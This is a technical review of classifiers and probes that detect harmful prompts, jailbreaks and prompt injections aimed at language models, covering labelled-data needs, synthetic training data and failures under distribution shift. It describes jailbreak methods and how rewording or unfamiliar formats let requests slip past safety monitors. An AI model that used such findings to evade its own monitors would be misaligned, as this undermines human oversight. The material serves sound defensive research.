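All these detectors rely on examples and judgements that the model's developer collected for training, as do guard models that accept a new policy. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, OpenAI used policy-labelling tasks to train the internal tool on which gpt-oss-safeguard is based. The operator saves labour because someone else has already done it, and many operators can benefit from the same labels.

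Refusal-based detectors also rely on the model developer's idea of harm. Some operators block political messages, as in the policy behind HiveTraceGuard-Pro, but a refusal-based detector built on a chatbot that readily discusses politics would have no basis for flagging them. A prompted judge can apply the operator's policy, but its accuracy still depends on how well its training prepared it to interpret the rules.

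If these detectors depend on safety training, they should do worse on models that have had less of it. The first-token results partly support this. Lin and colleagues tested the PAIR attack on models without any defence, and it succeeded on 69% of attempts against Vicuna 13B and none against Llama 2 7B, which suggests that Vicuna's safety training is weaker. First-token confidence alone worked well on Llama 2 but was no better than chance on Vicuna.

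Other results fit this explanation less well. Adding an instruction brought Vicuna 13B close to Llama 2, and re-triggering caught similar shares of AutoDAN-Turbo jailbreaks on the two models (65% and 68%). First-token confidence also detected jailbreaks written in cipher on Llama 2 with an AUROC of at least 0.96, even though such attacks succeed because safety training has not covered them. Low confidence may partly reflect an unfamiliar format, in which case the method would also flag harmless messages in cipher. Vicuna and Llama 2 differ in more than their safety training, so comparing one model before and after safety training would be a better test.

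Coverage can also vary greatly between attacks on the same model. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) includes an adapted version of GradSafe, a training-free detector that analyses a model's gradients, which determine how training would change its parameters. On LLaVA, its AUROC was 1.00 for one attack and 0.06 for another, so testing it only on the first attack would not have revealed its failure on the second.

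Model updates are also likely to cause problems, because they can change the activations and probabilities that these detectors use. Chen, Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't work equally well on all models and versions, because these respond differently to the same prompt. However, Lin and colleagues reported a defence success rate of 87% when they reused the tokens they had found for Qwen2.5 on the newer Qwen3-8B. Neither result shows how the false-positive rate changes if an operator keeps the old threshold after an update.

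Operators can depend less on the developer's training by adding a learned component, but they then need labelled harmful examples again. One version of Free Jailbreak Detection replaces the written instruction with embeddings trained on labelled prompts to make the model more certain of its first token after harmless prompts and less certain after jailbreaks. This makes the detector a trained classifier, even though the language model itself stays the same. On Vicuna 7B, the change raised the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.997 for AutoDAN jailbreaks and from 0.86 to 0.93 for cipher jailbreaks, which were not in the training data.

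## How many labelled examples a trained classifier needs

Rateike and colleagues assume that a trained classifier needs many labelled harmful examples, but they never tested theirs with fewer. Other researchers have trained harm classifiers on anywhere from 10 examples per class to more than 200,000 in total. Language models wrote every example in one training set of about 70,000 prompts.

### What the number depends on

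One of the trained detectors in Llorente-Saguer's April study uses the difference between the average activations of harmful and harmless prompts. It is simple enough that we can estimate how many examples it needs. Suppose a text has d activations, which vary independently and by the same amount, and the averages for harmful and harmless texts lie D standard deviations apart. With n examples of each class, the detector can only estimate the direction between the two averages, so the separation it achieves is about

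D′ = D / √(1 + 2d/(nD²)).

Its AUROC is Φ(D′/√2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At a false-positive rate of 1%, its true-positive rate is Φ(D′ − 2.33).

| Activations (d) | Separation (D) | Examples per class (n) | AUROC | True-positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 100 | 0.88 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1,000 | 0.97 | 65% |
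| 100 | 3 | 100 | 0.97 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 3 | Unlimited | 0.98 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.88 | 24% |

The number of examples needed is proportional to d, which here is also the number of fitted parameters. It depends even more on how well the activations already separate the two classes (D). When D falls from 3 to 2, the detector needs about ten times as many examples to reach an AUROC of 0.88.

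A shortage of training data reduces a classifier's performance more when the limit on false positives is strict. In the table, training on 1,000 examples per class gives almost the same AUROC as training on an unlimited number, but the true-positive rate is 10 percentage points lower. A strict limit also requires more harmless texts for setting the threshold. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an operator would need 10,000 harmless texts to see about ten false alarms.

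Real activations are correlated and some vary much more than others, so the formula shows the general pattern but not how many examples a particular model needs. In Llorente-Saguer's tests, this kind of detector had an AUROC of 0.975 with 100 examples per class, on models with 896 to 2,048 activations per layer.

Labelling errors raise the number further. If a random share ε of the labels in each class is wrong, the difference between the averages shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε, and the detector needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many examples. That is 1.6 times as many if 10% of labels are wrong and 2.8 times if 20% are. Extra data does not correct systematic errors, such as all annotators misreading the policy in the same way.

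The formula also assumes that all harmful texts differ from harmless ones in the same direction. If threats differ from harmless texts in one direction and weapon instructions in another, the classifier needs examples of both.

### Training sets of guard models

Fine-tuning a guard model usually adjusts billions of parameters, but it needs far fewer examples than the impossible number the formula would give. This is because the language model has already learned to distinguish many kinds of text, and fine-tuning only has to adapt what it has learned.

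Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, compare classifiers of very different sizes trained on the same public datasets. The next table gives F1 scores, as percentages, on each dataset's own test set. The small classifier is their 86-million-parameter baseline. The example counts, which include both harmful and harmless texts, come from Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*.

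| Training data | Examples | Larger model | F1 of larger model | F1 of small classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 31,452 | AegisGuard, 8 billion parameters | 86.8 | 87.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 86,759 | WildGuard, 7 billion | 88.9 | 87.2 |
| ToxicChat | 5,082 | ToxicChat-T5, 770 million | 82.2 | 76.6 |

On the two larger datasets, the small classifier scored within two points of guard models 80 to 90 times its size. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how much a pretrained model can learn from a given dataset.

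The similarity between the training and test data mattered more than the number of examples. The small classifier scored 77% on ToxicChat's test set after training on ToxicChat, but only 58% after training on WildGuardMix, which has 17 times as many examples. An operator may therefore gain more from a few thousand examples similar to the content it needs to classify than from a much larger general dataset.

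Public datasets save an operator the work of labelling only if they cover the operator's policy. *GRAID* (2025), which describes a way of generating extra training data, points out that commercial guard models often have to recognise attacks specific to one field. Public datasets do not cover these attacks, some of which may not seem harmful out of context.

### SIREN

Jiao and colleagues' own detector, SIREN, learns from a language model's activations and leaves the model unchanged. They build it in five steps:

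1. Run each labelled text through the model and average every node's activations over all tokens.
2. Fit a linear probe at each layer, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero.
3. Keep the nodes with the largest weights until they make up a chosen share of the total weight, usually 60% to 90%.
4. Multiply the remaining activations by (f − f_min)/(f_max − f_min), where f is the F1 score of that layer's probe on validation data. The best layer gets a weight of 1 and the worst a weight of 0.
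5. Combine the activations from all layers and train a small neural network on them.

With Qwen3-4B, a general model with 4 billion parameters, this means training 14 million parameters, about 250 times fewer than for a guard model of the same size. Training took six hours on high-end graphics hardware.

The next table compares SIREN with guard models that other developers fine-tuned from the same general models. It gives macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes), averaged over seven datasets.

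| General model | SIREN | Guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 85.6% | 81.7% (Qwen3Guard) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 85.7% | 70.7% (Llama Guard 3) |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.7% | 83.4% (Qwen3Guard) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.3% | 77.0% (Llama Guard 3) |

Part of SIREN's lead in this comparison probably comes from its training data. Jiao and colleagues trained it on the training portions of the same seven datasets, so it could learn how each one was labelled, while the guard models followed their developers' policies. On the OpenAI Moderation dataset, SIREN beat the larger Qwen3Guard by 13 points, but Qwen3Guard did slightly better on ToxicChat and WildGuardMix. SIREN also did better on Think, a set of models' written reasoning that was not in its training data, where its average lead was 11.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter models.

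The researchers also trained SIREN on the activations of the guard models themselves. It scored 87.6% with Qwen3Guard-4B and 87.1% with Llama Guard 3 8B, less than one point higher than with the corresponding general models. The guard models' earlier safety training therefore added very little when SIREN was trained on its own labelled examples.

SIREN shows that a classifier can work well with few fitted parameters, but it doesn't show whether few labels are enough. Jiao and colleagues used 236,528 labelled examples, a fifth of them for validation, and published no results for smaller training sets. On Llama 3.2 1B, SIREN scored 84.0% using only 571 of the model's 32,706 features, compared with 85.7% using all of them. This suggests that fewer labels might be enough, but the researchers needed the labels to find those 571 features.

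### Generating examples from written rules

Operators can avoid much of the labelling by having a language model write the examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this for content about chemical weapons.

The team first wrote a "constitution", a list of harmful and harmless categories in plain language. The harmful list includes acquiring or producing certain restricted chemicals. The harmless list includes explaining school chemistry and describing how to store household chemicals, along with unrelated topics such as gardening. The training data then came from four steps:

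1. A language model without safety training wrote requests for each category, and both harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. A second, prompted model removed any refusals.
3. Automatic transformations produced more versions of each text, for example by translating it, rephrasing it or putting it into a known jailbreak format.
4. The team added a pool of ordinary harmless texts from contractors.

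Each generated text gets its label from the request that produced it, so nobody has to label the texts one by one. To cover a new kind of harm, the team can change the constitution and generate a new dataset.

The team fine-tuned two classifiers on this data, one for prompts and one for responses. In an automated test, the classifiers and the protected model's safety training together stopped more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The classifiers increased the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

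Sharma and colleagues also compared the classifiers with prompted judges based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model than the one they had fine-tuned. The classifiers stopped more jailbreaks, even when the judge's prompt included 32 labelled examples. Adding examples generally improved the judge, unlike in Tillman and Mossing's tests. The difference may be because Sharma and colleagues chose examples that the judge had got wrong.

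Classifiers trained on larger subsets of the data caught substantially more jailbreaks at the same false-positive limit. The published curve gives only relative amounts of data, so it doesn't show how many examples were enough. Adding texts generated from the harmless categories also improved robustness by more than 40%, even though the training data already included the pool of ordinary texts.

### Cheaper classifiers trained on generated data

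A second Anthropic team tested whether a classifier could reuse the computation of the model it protects. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained several detectors on about 70,000 generated prompts, half of which asked for information about biological weapons. The harmful test prompts were about 4,000 generated ones and 2,500 that people had written while attacking an earlier system.

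Some of the detectors were probes. The simplest averages the activations over the whole prompt, which can hide a short harmful passage in a long text. Another gives each token t a score s_t and computes a moving average

e_t = 0.5 s_t + 0.5 e_{t−1},

then uses the highest value of e_t as the prompt's score. If 20 consecutive tokens in a prompt of 1,000 score 0.9 and the others score 0.1, the overall average is only 0.116, but the moving average reaches almost 0.9. A third probe adds a question about biological weapons to the end of the prompt and uses the activations of the last token.

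The team also retrained only the final layer of the protected model, using a separate copy so that the model's ordinary answers did not change. The next table compares these detectors with separate classifiers of four sizes. Figures marked "about" are illustrative, because Anthropic does not disclose its models' architecture.

| Detector | Extra computation, as a share of the protected model's | Performance |
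|---|---|---|
| Large separate classifier | 25% | Best of the four separate classifiers |
| One retrained layer | About 4% | Similar to the large classifier |
| Medium separate classifier | 9% | Better than the probes |
| Probe with added question | 3% | Between the small and medium classifiers |
| Moving-average probe | About 0.1% | Between the small and medium classifiers |
| Small separate classifier | 2% | Worse than the two probes above |
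| Very small separate classifier | 0.6% | Better than the simple average probe |
| Simple average probe | About 0.1% | Worst |

The retrained layer therefore performed about as well as the large separate classifier with roughly a sixth of the compute. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one brought no clear improvement, which again suggests that fitting more parameters adds little once a model has useful activations. These results come from fixed test sets, and the team warns that attackers who target the new detectors directly might defeat them more easily.

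Anthropic's later system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), combines a probe with a separate classifier. The team trained the probe on about a quarter of their dataset and found that more examples did not improve it, whereas Sharma and colleagues' fully fine-tuned classifiers had kept improving with more data. This may be because a detector with fewer parameters needs fewer examples, but the two teams used different models and data. Neither team has published the absolute number of examples.

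The researchers trained one version of the probe on category labels from the generation process and another on probabilities from a classifier they had already trained, and the two performed about equally well. On jailbreaks written by people, the probe did almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

In the full system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the separate classifier, and the system combines their scores. During a month-long trial on real traffic, the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. It used about 40 times less computation than a single classifier that processes every exchange in full. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it and found one serious weakness, but no method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

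### Adapting to a new harm from a few examples

When a new kind of harmful text appears, an operator may have only a few real examples. Peng, Michael and colleagues (*Rapid Response*, 2024) tested whether a language model could turn these into a training set. For each of six jailbreak styles, they gave the model one or a few successful jailbreaks and asked it to write 1,000 similar ones for other harmful requests.

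They then fine-tuned an existing guard model, Llama Guard 2, on these variants and on harmless chatbot prompts. With one real example per style, this cut the success rate of new jailbreaks in the same styles by a factor of more than 240, and that of jailbreaks using an unfamiliar variant of a style by a factor of more than 15. They set the guard model's threshold to refuse as many prompts as before, so the improvement did not come from blocking more.

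Peng and colleagues also trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on numerical representations of the same prompts. It has far fewer parameters than the guard model but performed worse on unfamiliar variants. The guard model's prior training was more useful here than having few parameters to fit. Generating more variants helped much more than using a better model to write them.

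These results concern new ways of asking for familiar kinds of harmful content. Llama Guard 2's developer had already trained it on labelled data to recognise harmful requests, so six real examples were enough to adapt it. Building the classifier from scratch would have required more.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a commercial guard model that can learn new harm categories. For each category, its developers supply a description and at least 30 examples. A language model then writes more examples on other topics within the category, such as baccarat if the gambling examples were about Texas hold'em. It also writes harmless texts on the same subject, because a classifier whose harmless training examples were all unrelated to gambling could learn to block every mention of it.

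*BARRED* (2026) reports good results without any labelled examples. The method starts with a description of the policy and a few unlabelled texts. Language models then write borderline cases and debate whether each one has the right label. On four tasks, including checking whether conversations followed a company's policy, 3-billion-parameter models trained on this data matched or beat much larger general models and specialised guard models. Not all of these tasks involve harmful content, but the results show that an operator can train a classifier for a new policy without first collecting labelled examples.

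### The limits of generated examples

Generating data addresses much of Rateike and colleagues' concern about labelling costs and annotators' distress. Sharma and colleagues corrected weaknesses in their classifiers by generating new data rather than collecting it by hand. Annotators who check a sample of 500 texts instead of labelling 70,000 would read 99% fewer. People still have to write the policy and check some disturbing texts, and those who test a system by attacking it also see harmful answers.

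Generated data also reflects the weaknesses of the model that wrote it. Even models without safety training sometimes refuse a request or drift off topic, and Sharma and colleagues found that training on the resulting texts can make a classifier worse. Most operators have access only to models with safety training, which will refuse more often, so their generated data may have the fewest examples of the most serious harms. A model is also unlikely to write slang that appeared after its training, so generated data does not fully solve the problem of changing language.

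Generated examples may also be too easy. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) tested generated images, including images of welds. Classifiers recognised these more often than comparable real images, which suggests that they learned little about difficult cases from the generated ones. Generated text can have a similar problem. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), adding generated variants of the training prompts had only a limited effect on a small guard model's results on ToxicChat.

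Training examples can also be too close to the boundary between harmful and harmless content. Sharma and colleagues left one set of generated attacks out of their chemical-weapons training data because its supposedly harmless texts were so similar to the harmful categories that they acted like labelling errors.

A classifier may also learn the style of the generated texts instead of the harm, much as AdvBench's harmful prompts could be identified by their full stops. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* tries to prevent this by rewriting harmless texts in the same form as the harmful ones, so that form alone does not predict the label.

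Operators still need some real harmful texts to test a classifier, even if they train it entirely on generated ones. Rateike and colleagues' premise holds only in part. A trained classifier must learn from some harmful examples, real or generated, but it often doesn't need a large hand-labelled set, especially if it starts from a model that already separates harmful from harmless texts well.

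## Performance on kinds of harm not seen before

The texts a detector processes in use often differ from those its developers worked with, a difference researchers call distribution shift. Whether training-free detectors cope with it better than trained classifiers depends on what changes. They might be expected to, because a detector that has learned nothing about particular harms should treat new and old harms alike.

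### What can change

Harmful texts may come from a new source, such as another platform or benchmark, while the kind of harm stays the same. This should mainly reduce the performance of trained classifiers, because they can learn features of their training source that are unrelated to harm.

The topic may also be new. A classifier trained on threats and hate speech can recognise fraud only if the fraud resembles those harms. One-class detectors and subset scans do not distinguish between topics. A prompted judge needs only an extra sentence in its policy to cover the new topic, if the underlying model has learned enough about it.

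A change of wording, language or format can make any kind of detector less accurate. A trained classifier may depend on words that no longer appear. A one-class detector will tend to miss a harmful request phrased like an ordinary one, and a judge may not recognise the request.

Harmless traffic changes too, for example when a company adds an email assistant to its chatbot. One-class detectors and subset scans should then raise the most false alarms, because they treat any departure from their reference set as a sign of harm. A trained classifier can ignore an unfamiliar feature that does not help to separate harmful from harmless text, but it may still flag harmless texts unlike any in its training data.

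A new test set usually combines several of these changes, so a drop in performance on it rarely has a single identifiable cause.

### How a classifier learns the source of a text

Researchers often build training sets by combining existing collections, many of which contain only harmful or only harmless texts. Any feature that identifies such a collection also predicts the label, as the full stops in AdvBench did. Testing on held-back texts from the same collections does not reveal whether a classifier relies on such a feature, because the feature predicts the labels of those texts too.

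*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows how much a classifier could gain by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. The study covers 105,034 prompts from 17 datasets. Six contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. "Malicious" includes harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which hide instructions for a language model in material it reads, such as an email. A simple classifier could identify a prompt's dataset with 89% accuracy using the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, and with 97% accuracy using features from a sparse autoencoder. The published dataset sizes imply that a classifier could label about 90% of the prompts correctly just by identifying each prompt's dataset and choosing the more common label in it.

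In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested how probes perform when the source of the data changes. They trained the probes on last-layer activations from seven language models, using one harmful dataset and one harmless dataset, Alpaca. The next table gives the probes' accuracy for two of the models.

| Model | Harmful training data | Same sources | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
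|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 85.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

After training on ForbiddenQuestions, the probe on the larger model classified almost every harmful prompt from the new sources as harmless. A likely reason is that ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist largely of instructions. A probe that had learned to tell questions from instructions would produce this result.

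Three further experiments support the same conclusion. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, was 84% to 100% accurate on the original collections, and mostly above 95%. Classifying the texts therefore required little understanding of them.

In the second experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping its grammar and length, so a prompt about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca with Llama 3.1 8B classified only 20.6% of the altered AdvBench prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, the figure rose to 96.0%. The probe had evidently reacted to how AdvBench prompts are phrased.

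Finally, probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which suggests that they also relied on individual words.

These experiments are close to a worst case because they use only one harmful and one harmless collection, so almost any difference between the two predicts the label. The experiments also measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, and a different threshold might have recovered part of the loss.

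### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Training on many datasets should make shortcuts less useful, because a feature that identifies one harmful dataset may not appear in the others. Fomin tested this by leaving out each dataset in turn, training a probe on the rest and testing it on the one left out. The next table compares the resulting AUROC with that of an ordinary test, in which training and test prompts come from the same datasets.

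| Model | Ordinary test | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The probes did far better than chance on new datasets, so they had learned something general. But on Llama, the share of malicious-harmless pairs they ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

Detection rates varied widely between datasets, which the average does not show. At a fixed threshold, the Llama probe caught 91% of AdvBench prompts but only 43% of HarmBench prompts, although both are collections of harmful requests. It caught 99% of the prompt injections in the InjecAgent dataset, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. The ordinary test did not reveal this difference between models, since the AUROC was almost the same on all four.

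Unfamiliar harmless text also caused errors. The Llama probe flagged 0.4% of the prompts in Dolly, a set of instructions similar to others in the training data, but 17.4% of emails from the company Enron. If an operator's harmless traffic went from all Dolly-like prompts to half Enron-like emails, the false-positive rate would rise from 0.4% to 8.9%.

The choice of training data can prevent some of these errors. Islam and Surdeanu tested their small classifier, LEG, on XSTest's harmless prompts. It flagged 40% of them as harmful when trained on Aegis 2.0, 7% when trained on ToxicChat and 6% when trained on WildGuardMix.

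Fomin tried seven ways to make the probes less dependent on the source, such as giving small datasets more weight. None raised accuracy on left-out datasets by more than 0.7 percentage points. Removing the 16 directions in activation space that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, whereas removing random directions had almost no effect. Some of the directions that identify a dataset seem to carry information about harm too, which would make it difficult to remove the dataset information without also losing information about harm.

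Shortcuts may not explain the whole gap. When Fomin removed 14 features that looked like shortcuts, AUROC changed by only 0.1 percentage points, apparently because other features took their place. Some of the left-out datasets also contain attacks that few other datasets cover, so the probe may have lacked relevant examples.

Adding an instruction to the prompt before applying the probe helps slightly. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) appended a request to classify the prompt as malicious or benign, much as Tillman and Mossing did with their prompted probes. On datasets left out of training, this raised AUROC by 3.8 percentage points on a Llama model, 3.2 on a Gemma model and 0.6 on a Qwen model, where the probe already did very well. On Llama and Gemma, asking the model to sort prompts into classes A and B, without mentioning harm, worked about equally well. The improvement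 therefore does not show that the probe had begun to measure harmfulness itself, and David and Fomin do not claim that it does.

### New topics of harm

A new topic can be much easier for a classifier than a new source. Islam and Surdeanu removed every example of four randomly chosen topics from WildGuardMix, trained their classifier on the rest, and reported its F1 scores on the missing topics.

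| Topic | All topics in training | Four topics removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3% | 62.2% |
| Disinformation | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7% | 100.0% |

The classifier detected three of the four topics about as well as it did after full training. The remaining training data probably helped, because it included toxic language, cyberattacks and a second category of misinformation. The classifier did worse on copyright violations, which have less in common with other harms, since a request for the text of a novel may not sound hostile or dangerous. If each topic's test set contains only harmful prompts, the F1 of 62.2% on copyright corresponds to a recall of 45%, compared with 77% after full training.

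The topics left out of training came from the same dataset as the training examples, so the writing style stayed the same. This helps isolate the effect of topic, but it also makes the test easier than most changes an operator will face.

Fomin's study also includes a harder test, which leaves whole categories of harmful data out of training. The probe caught 71% of plain harmful requests when either AdvBench or HarmBench was left out, but only 45% when both were. In the second case, its training data still contained jailbreaks and prompt injections but no collection of plain harmful requests. For jailbreaks and for injections hidden in emails, code or tool results, leaving out the whole category lowered the detection rate by only about one percentage point more than leaving out a single dataset. Training on one dataset in these categories evidently did little to help the probe detect attacks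 from the others.

Adding more topics to the training data may also have a drawback. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* that different harms can interfere with each other in one model because each needs its own boundary between what is acceptable and what is not. For example, if an AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools) deletes emails without permission, it breaks a rule for agents, but the deletion may not count as harmful under an ordinary content policy.

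The study combined nine datasets into GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 samples with 15 categories of harm. It compared guard models fine-tuned on all the categories with RouteGuard, which passes each conversation to one or more of five specialised classifiers. The next table gives the F1 for unsafe texts on familiar sources and on two sources left out of training, ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation.

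| Detector | Familiar sources | Left-out sources |
|---|---|---|
| RouteGuard-8B | 91.5% | 66.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 90.5% | 66.1% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 90.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.3% | 36.9% |

RouteGuard's lead over the best single model was tiny on both kinds of source, so these results give little support to the idea that interference prevents a single model from separating safe and unsafe texts. Specialisation helped more with identifying the category of harm in texts from left-out sources, where RouteGuard's F1 across all category labels was 53.0%, against 46.4% for Llama Guard 3.

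F1 fell for all four detectors partly because harmful texts were rarer in the left-out test set, which tends to lower F1. The published figures imply that harmful texts made up more than half of the familiar test set but less than a quarter of the left-out one. This difference cannot explain Qwen3Guard's much larger drop. The same figures imply that Qwen3Guard caught between 23% and 35% of the harmful texts from the left-out sources, while Llama Guard 3 caught at least 62%.

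A system of specialised classifiers is also easier to extend than a single model. To add a group of harms to RouteGuard, Mo and colleagues trained one new specialist and readjusted the routing model on 20% of the data. This preserved performance on earlier categories better than fine-tuning a single model on each new group in turn.

### Newly written prompts

A benchmark that a team left out of its training data may still resemble that data. Islam and Surdeanu found that about 10% of the prompts in the Aegis 2.0 test set were worded almost identically to a prompt in WildGuardMix's training data. Outsiders often cannot check which benchmarks developers used to train published guard models.

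In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. All ten were less accurate on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 percentage points. Young suspects that some models had learned from the public benchmarks.

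The study cannot confirm this, because the new prompts also differ from the public ones in content and in their share of harmless texts. Only 10 of the 145 new prompts are harmless, compared with about 500 of the 1,300 public ones, so a model that never flagged anything would score about 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones. With 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, so chance alone could explain Granite Guardian's drop in accuracy, but not Qwen3Guard's. Granite Guardian's small drop also does not mean that its accuracy was high.

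### New wording, languages and formats

Rewording a harmful request can have a large effect on whether detectors flag it, even if the intent stays the same. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven detectors on 647 harmful requests, each written at three levels of explicitness. Language models and human annotators checked that the intent had not changed. Karne set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary chatbot prompts. The next table gives the share of harmful requests flagged at each level and the AUROC for the indirect versions.

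| Detector | Indirect | Direct | Blunt | AUROC, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 0.70 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 0.85 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 0.96 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 0.86 |
| Linear probe | 43% | 79% | 94% | 0.91 |
| Attention probe | 45% | 94% | 99% | 0.92 |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 72% | 87% | 0.83 |

Every detector flagged fewer requests as the wording became less explicit. gpt-oss-safeguard, the guard model that reads a written policy, was the least affected, but it missed about a quarter of the bluntest requests. The problem looks much milder when measured by AUROC. WildGuard still scored indirect harmful requests above harmless ones in 96% of pairs, but nearly half of those indirect requests fell below its threshold for flagging.

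When a request was worded more mildly, the protected model's activations also indicated less harm, and the model refused less often. Probes on those activations therefore tended to miss the requests that the model would answer. A training-free detector that relies on signs of refusal would probably have the same weakness.

A probe can acquire this weakness from its labelled examples. To reproduce Latent Guard, *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) used 100 harmful requests that each model had refused and 100 harmless ones that it had answered. With these examples, a difference in activations could reflect either harm or refusal. The researchers also tried adding harmful requests that the models had answered, but these were so rare that refused requests still made up at least 95% of the harmful examples for 14 of 15 models.

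More varied training data can help. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on all three wordings of each harmful request, which raised its recall on requests that the model would answer from 24% to 98%. Training on the same requests without the rewritten versions raised it only to 42%. The varied wordings also caused more false alarms, because the classifier began to treat indirect phrasing as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests in several wordings reduced the false alarms, and recall was then 89%. The improvement carried over to benchmarks not in the training data.

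There is less evidence on new languages. When Fomin left a collection of multilingual jailbreaks out of the training data, the probe caught 56% of them, but their source and style were also new to it. Ganguly and colleagues' multilingual test did not measure false alarms on harmless messages in an unfamiliar language.

Guard models trained on prompts and replies often fail on the logs of AI agents, even when the harm is familiar. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite 1,000 labelled cases as conversations and as logs of one or more agents. They then fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3Guard on all the versions, with an added objective that encouraged similar internal representations for the same case in different formats.

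F1 rose by 56.6 percentage points on a benchmark of agent logs and by 60.5 and 18.3 points on two benchmarks that require the detector to apply a supplied policy, but fell by about 0.35 points on ordinary prompts and responses. The training data already included agent logs, so the first benchmark tested a new layout rather than an entirely new format. Even so, 1,000 cases corrected most of a failure that a much larger set of ordinary prompts and responses had not prevented.

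All of these tests use fixed collections of texts, and people who deliberately try to evade a detector can cause larger drops.

### Whether training-free detectors generalise better

A one-class detector is trained without examples of harm, so its performance cannot drop on a kind of harm just because that kind is new. But it may do badly on all kinds of harm, so the fair comparison is with a trained classifier's performance on new data, after the drop.

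In Llorente-Saguer's April study, the direction he trained on AdvBench lost between a quarter and a third of its recall on new sources, but it still did far better than the detectors based on perplexity or harmless prompts.

Prompted judges are a stronger argument for training-free detection. Fomin compared a judge with the probe, using Llama 3.1 8B for both, and with two trained classifiers from Meta, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2. Prompt Guard 2 is a small model for detecting jailbreaks and prompt injections. The table shows each detector's recall. It uses the stricter of two thresholds for the probe because that brings the probe's false-positive rate closer to the judge's.

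| Type of text | Probe, dataset left out | Prompted judge | Llama Guard 3 | Prompt Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 64.7% | 85.8% | 97.4% | 36.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 59.5% | 60.0% | 28.9% | 48.5% |
| Injections in emails, code and tables | 53.1% | 7.1% | 27.4% | 37.3% |
| Injections in tool results | 91.5% | 21.5% | – | – |
| Attempts to extract secrets | 68.7% | 31.8% | 15.2% | 100.0% |
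| Harmless texts flagged | 3.7% | 4.4% | 3.0% | 0.4% |

The prompted judge was much worse than the probe at finding injections and attempts to extract secrets, but the two were level on jailbreaks at similar false-positive rates. The judge found many more of the harmful requests, even at the probe's looser threshold, where the probe's recall was 69.7%. These results do not support the conclusion in Zenity Labs' *Looking Inside*, an account of the same research for practitioners, that prompting the model is worse than probing it in every category.

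Safety training mainly covers plain harmful requests, so the judge's success on them does not mean that it generalised to unknown harms. An instruction hidden in an email, by contrast, may look like ordinary text. Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained on labelled examples, had similar strengths and caught more harmful requests than the judge.

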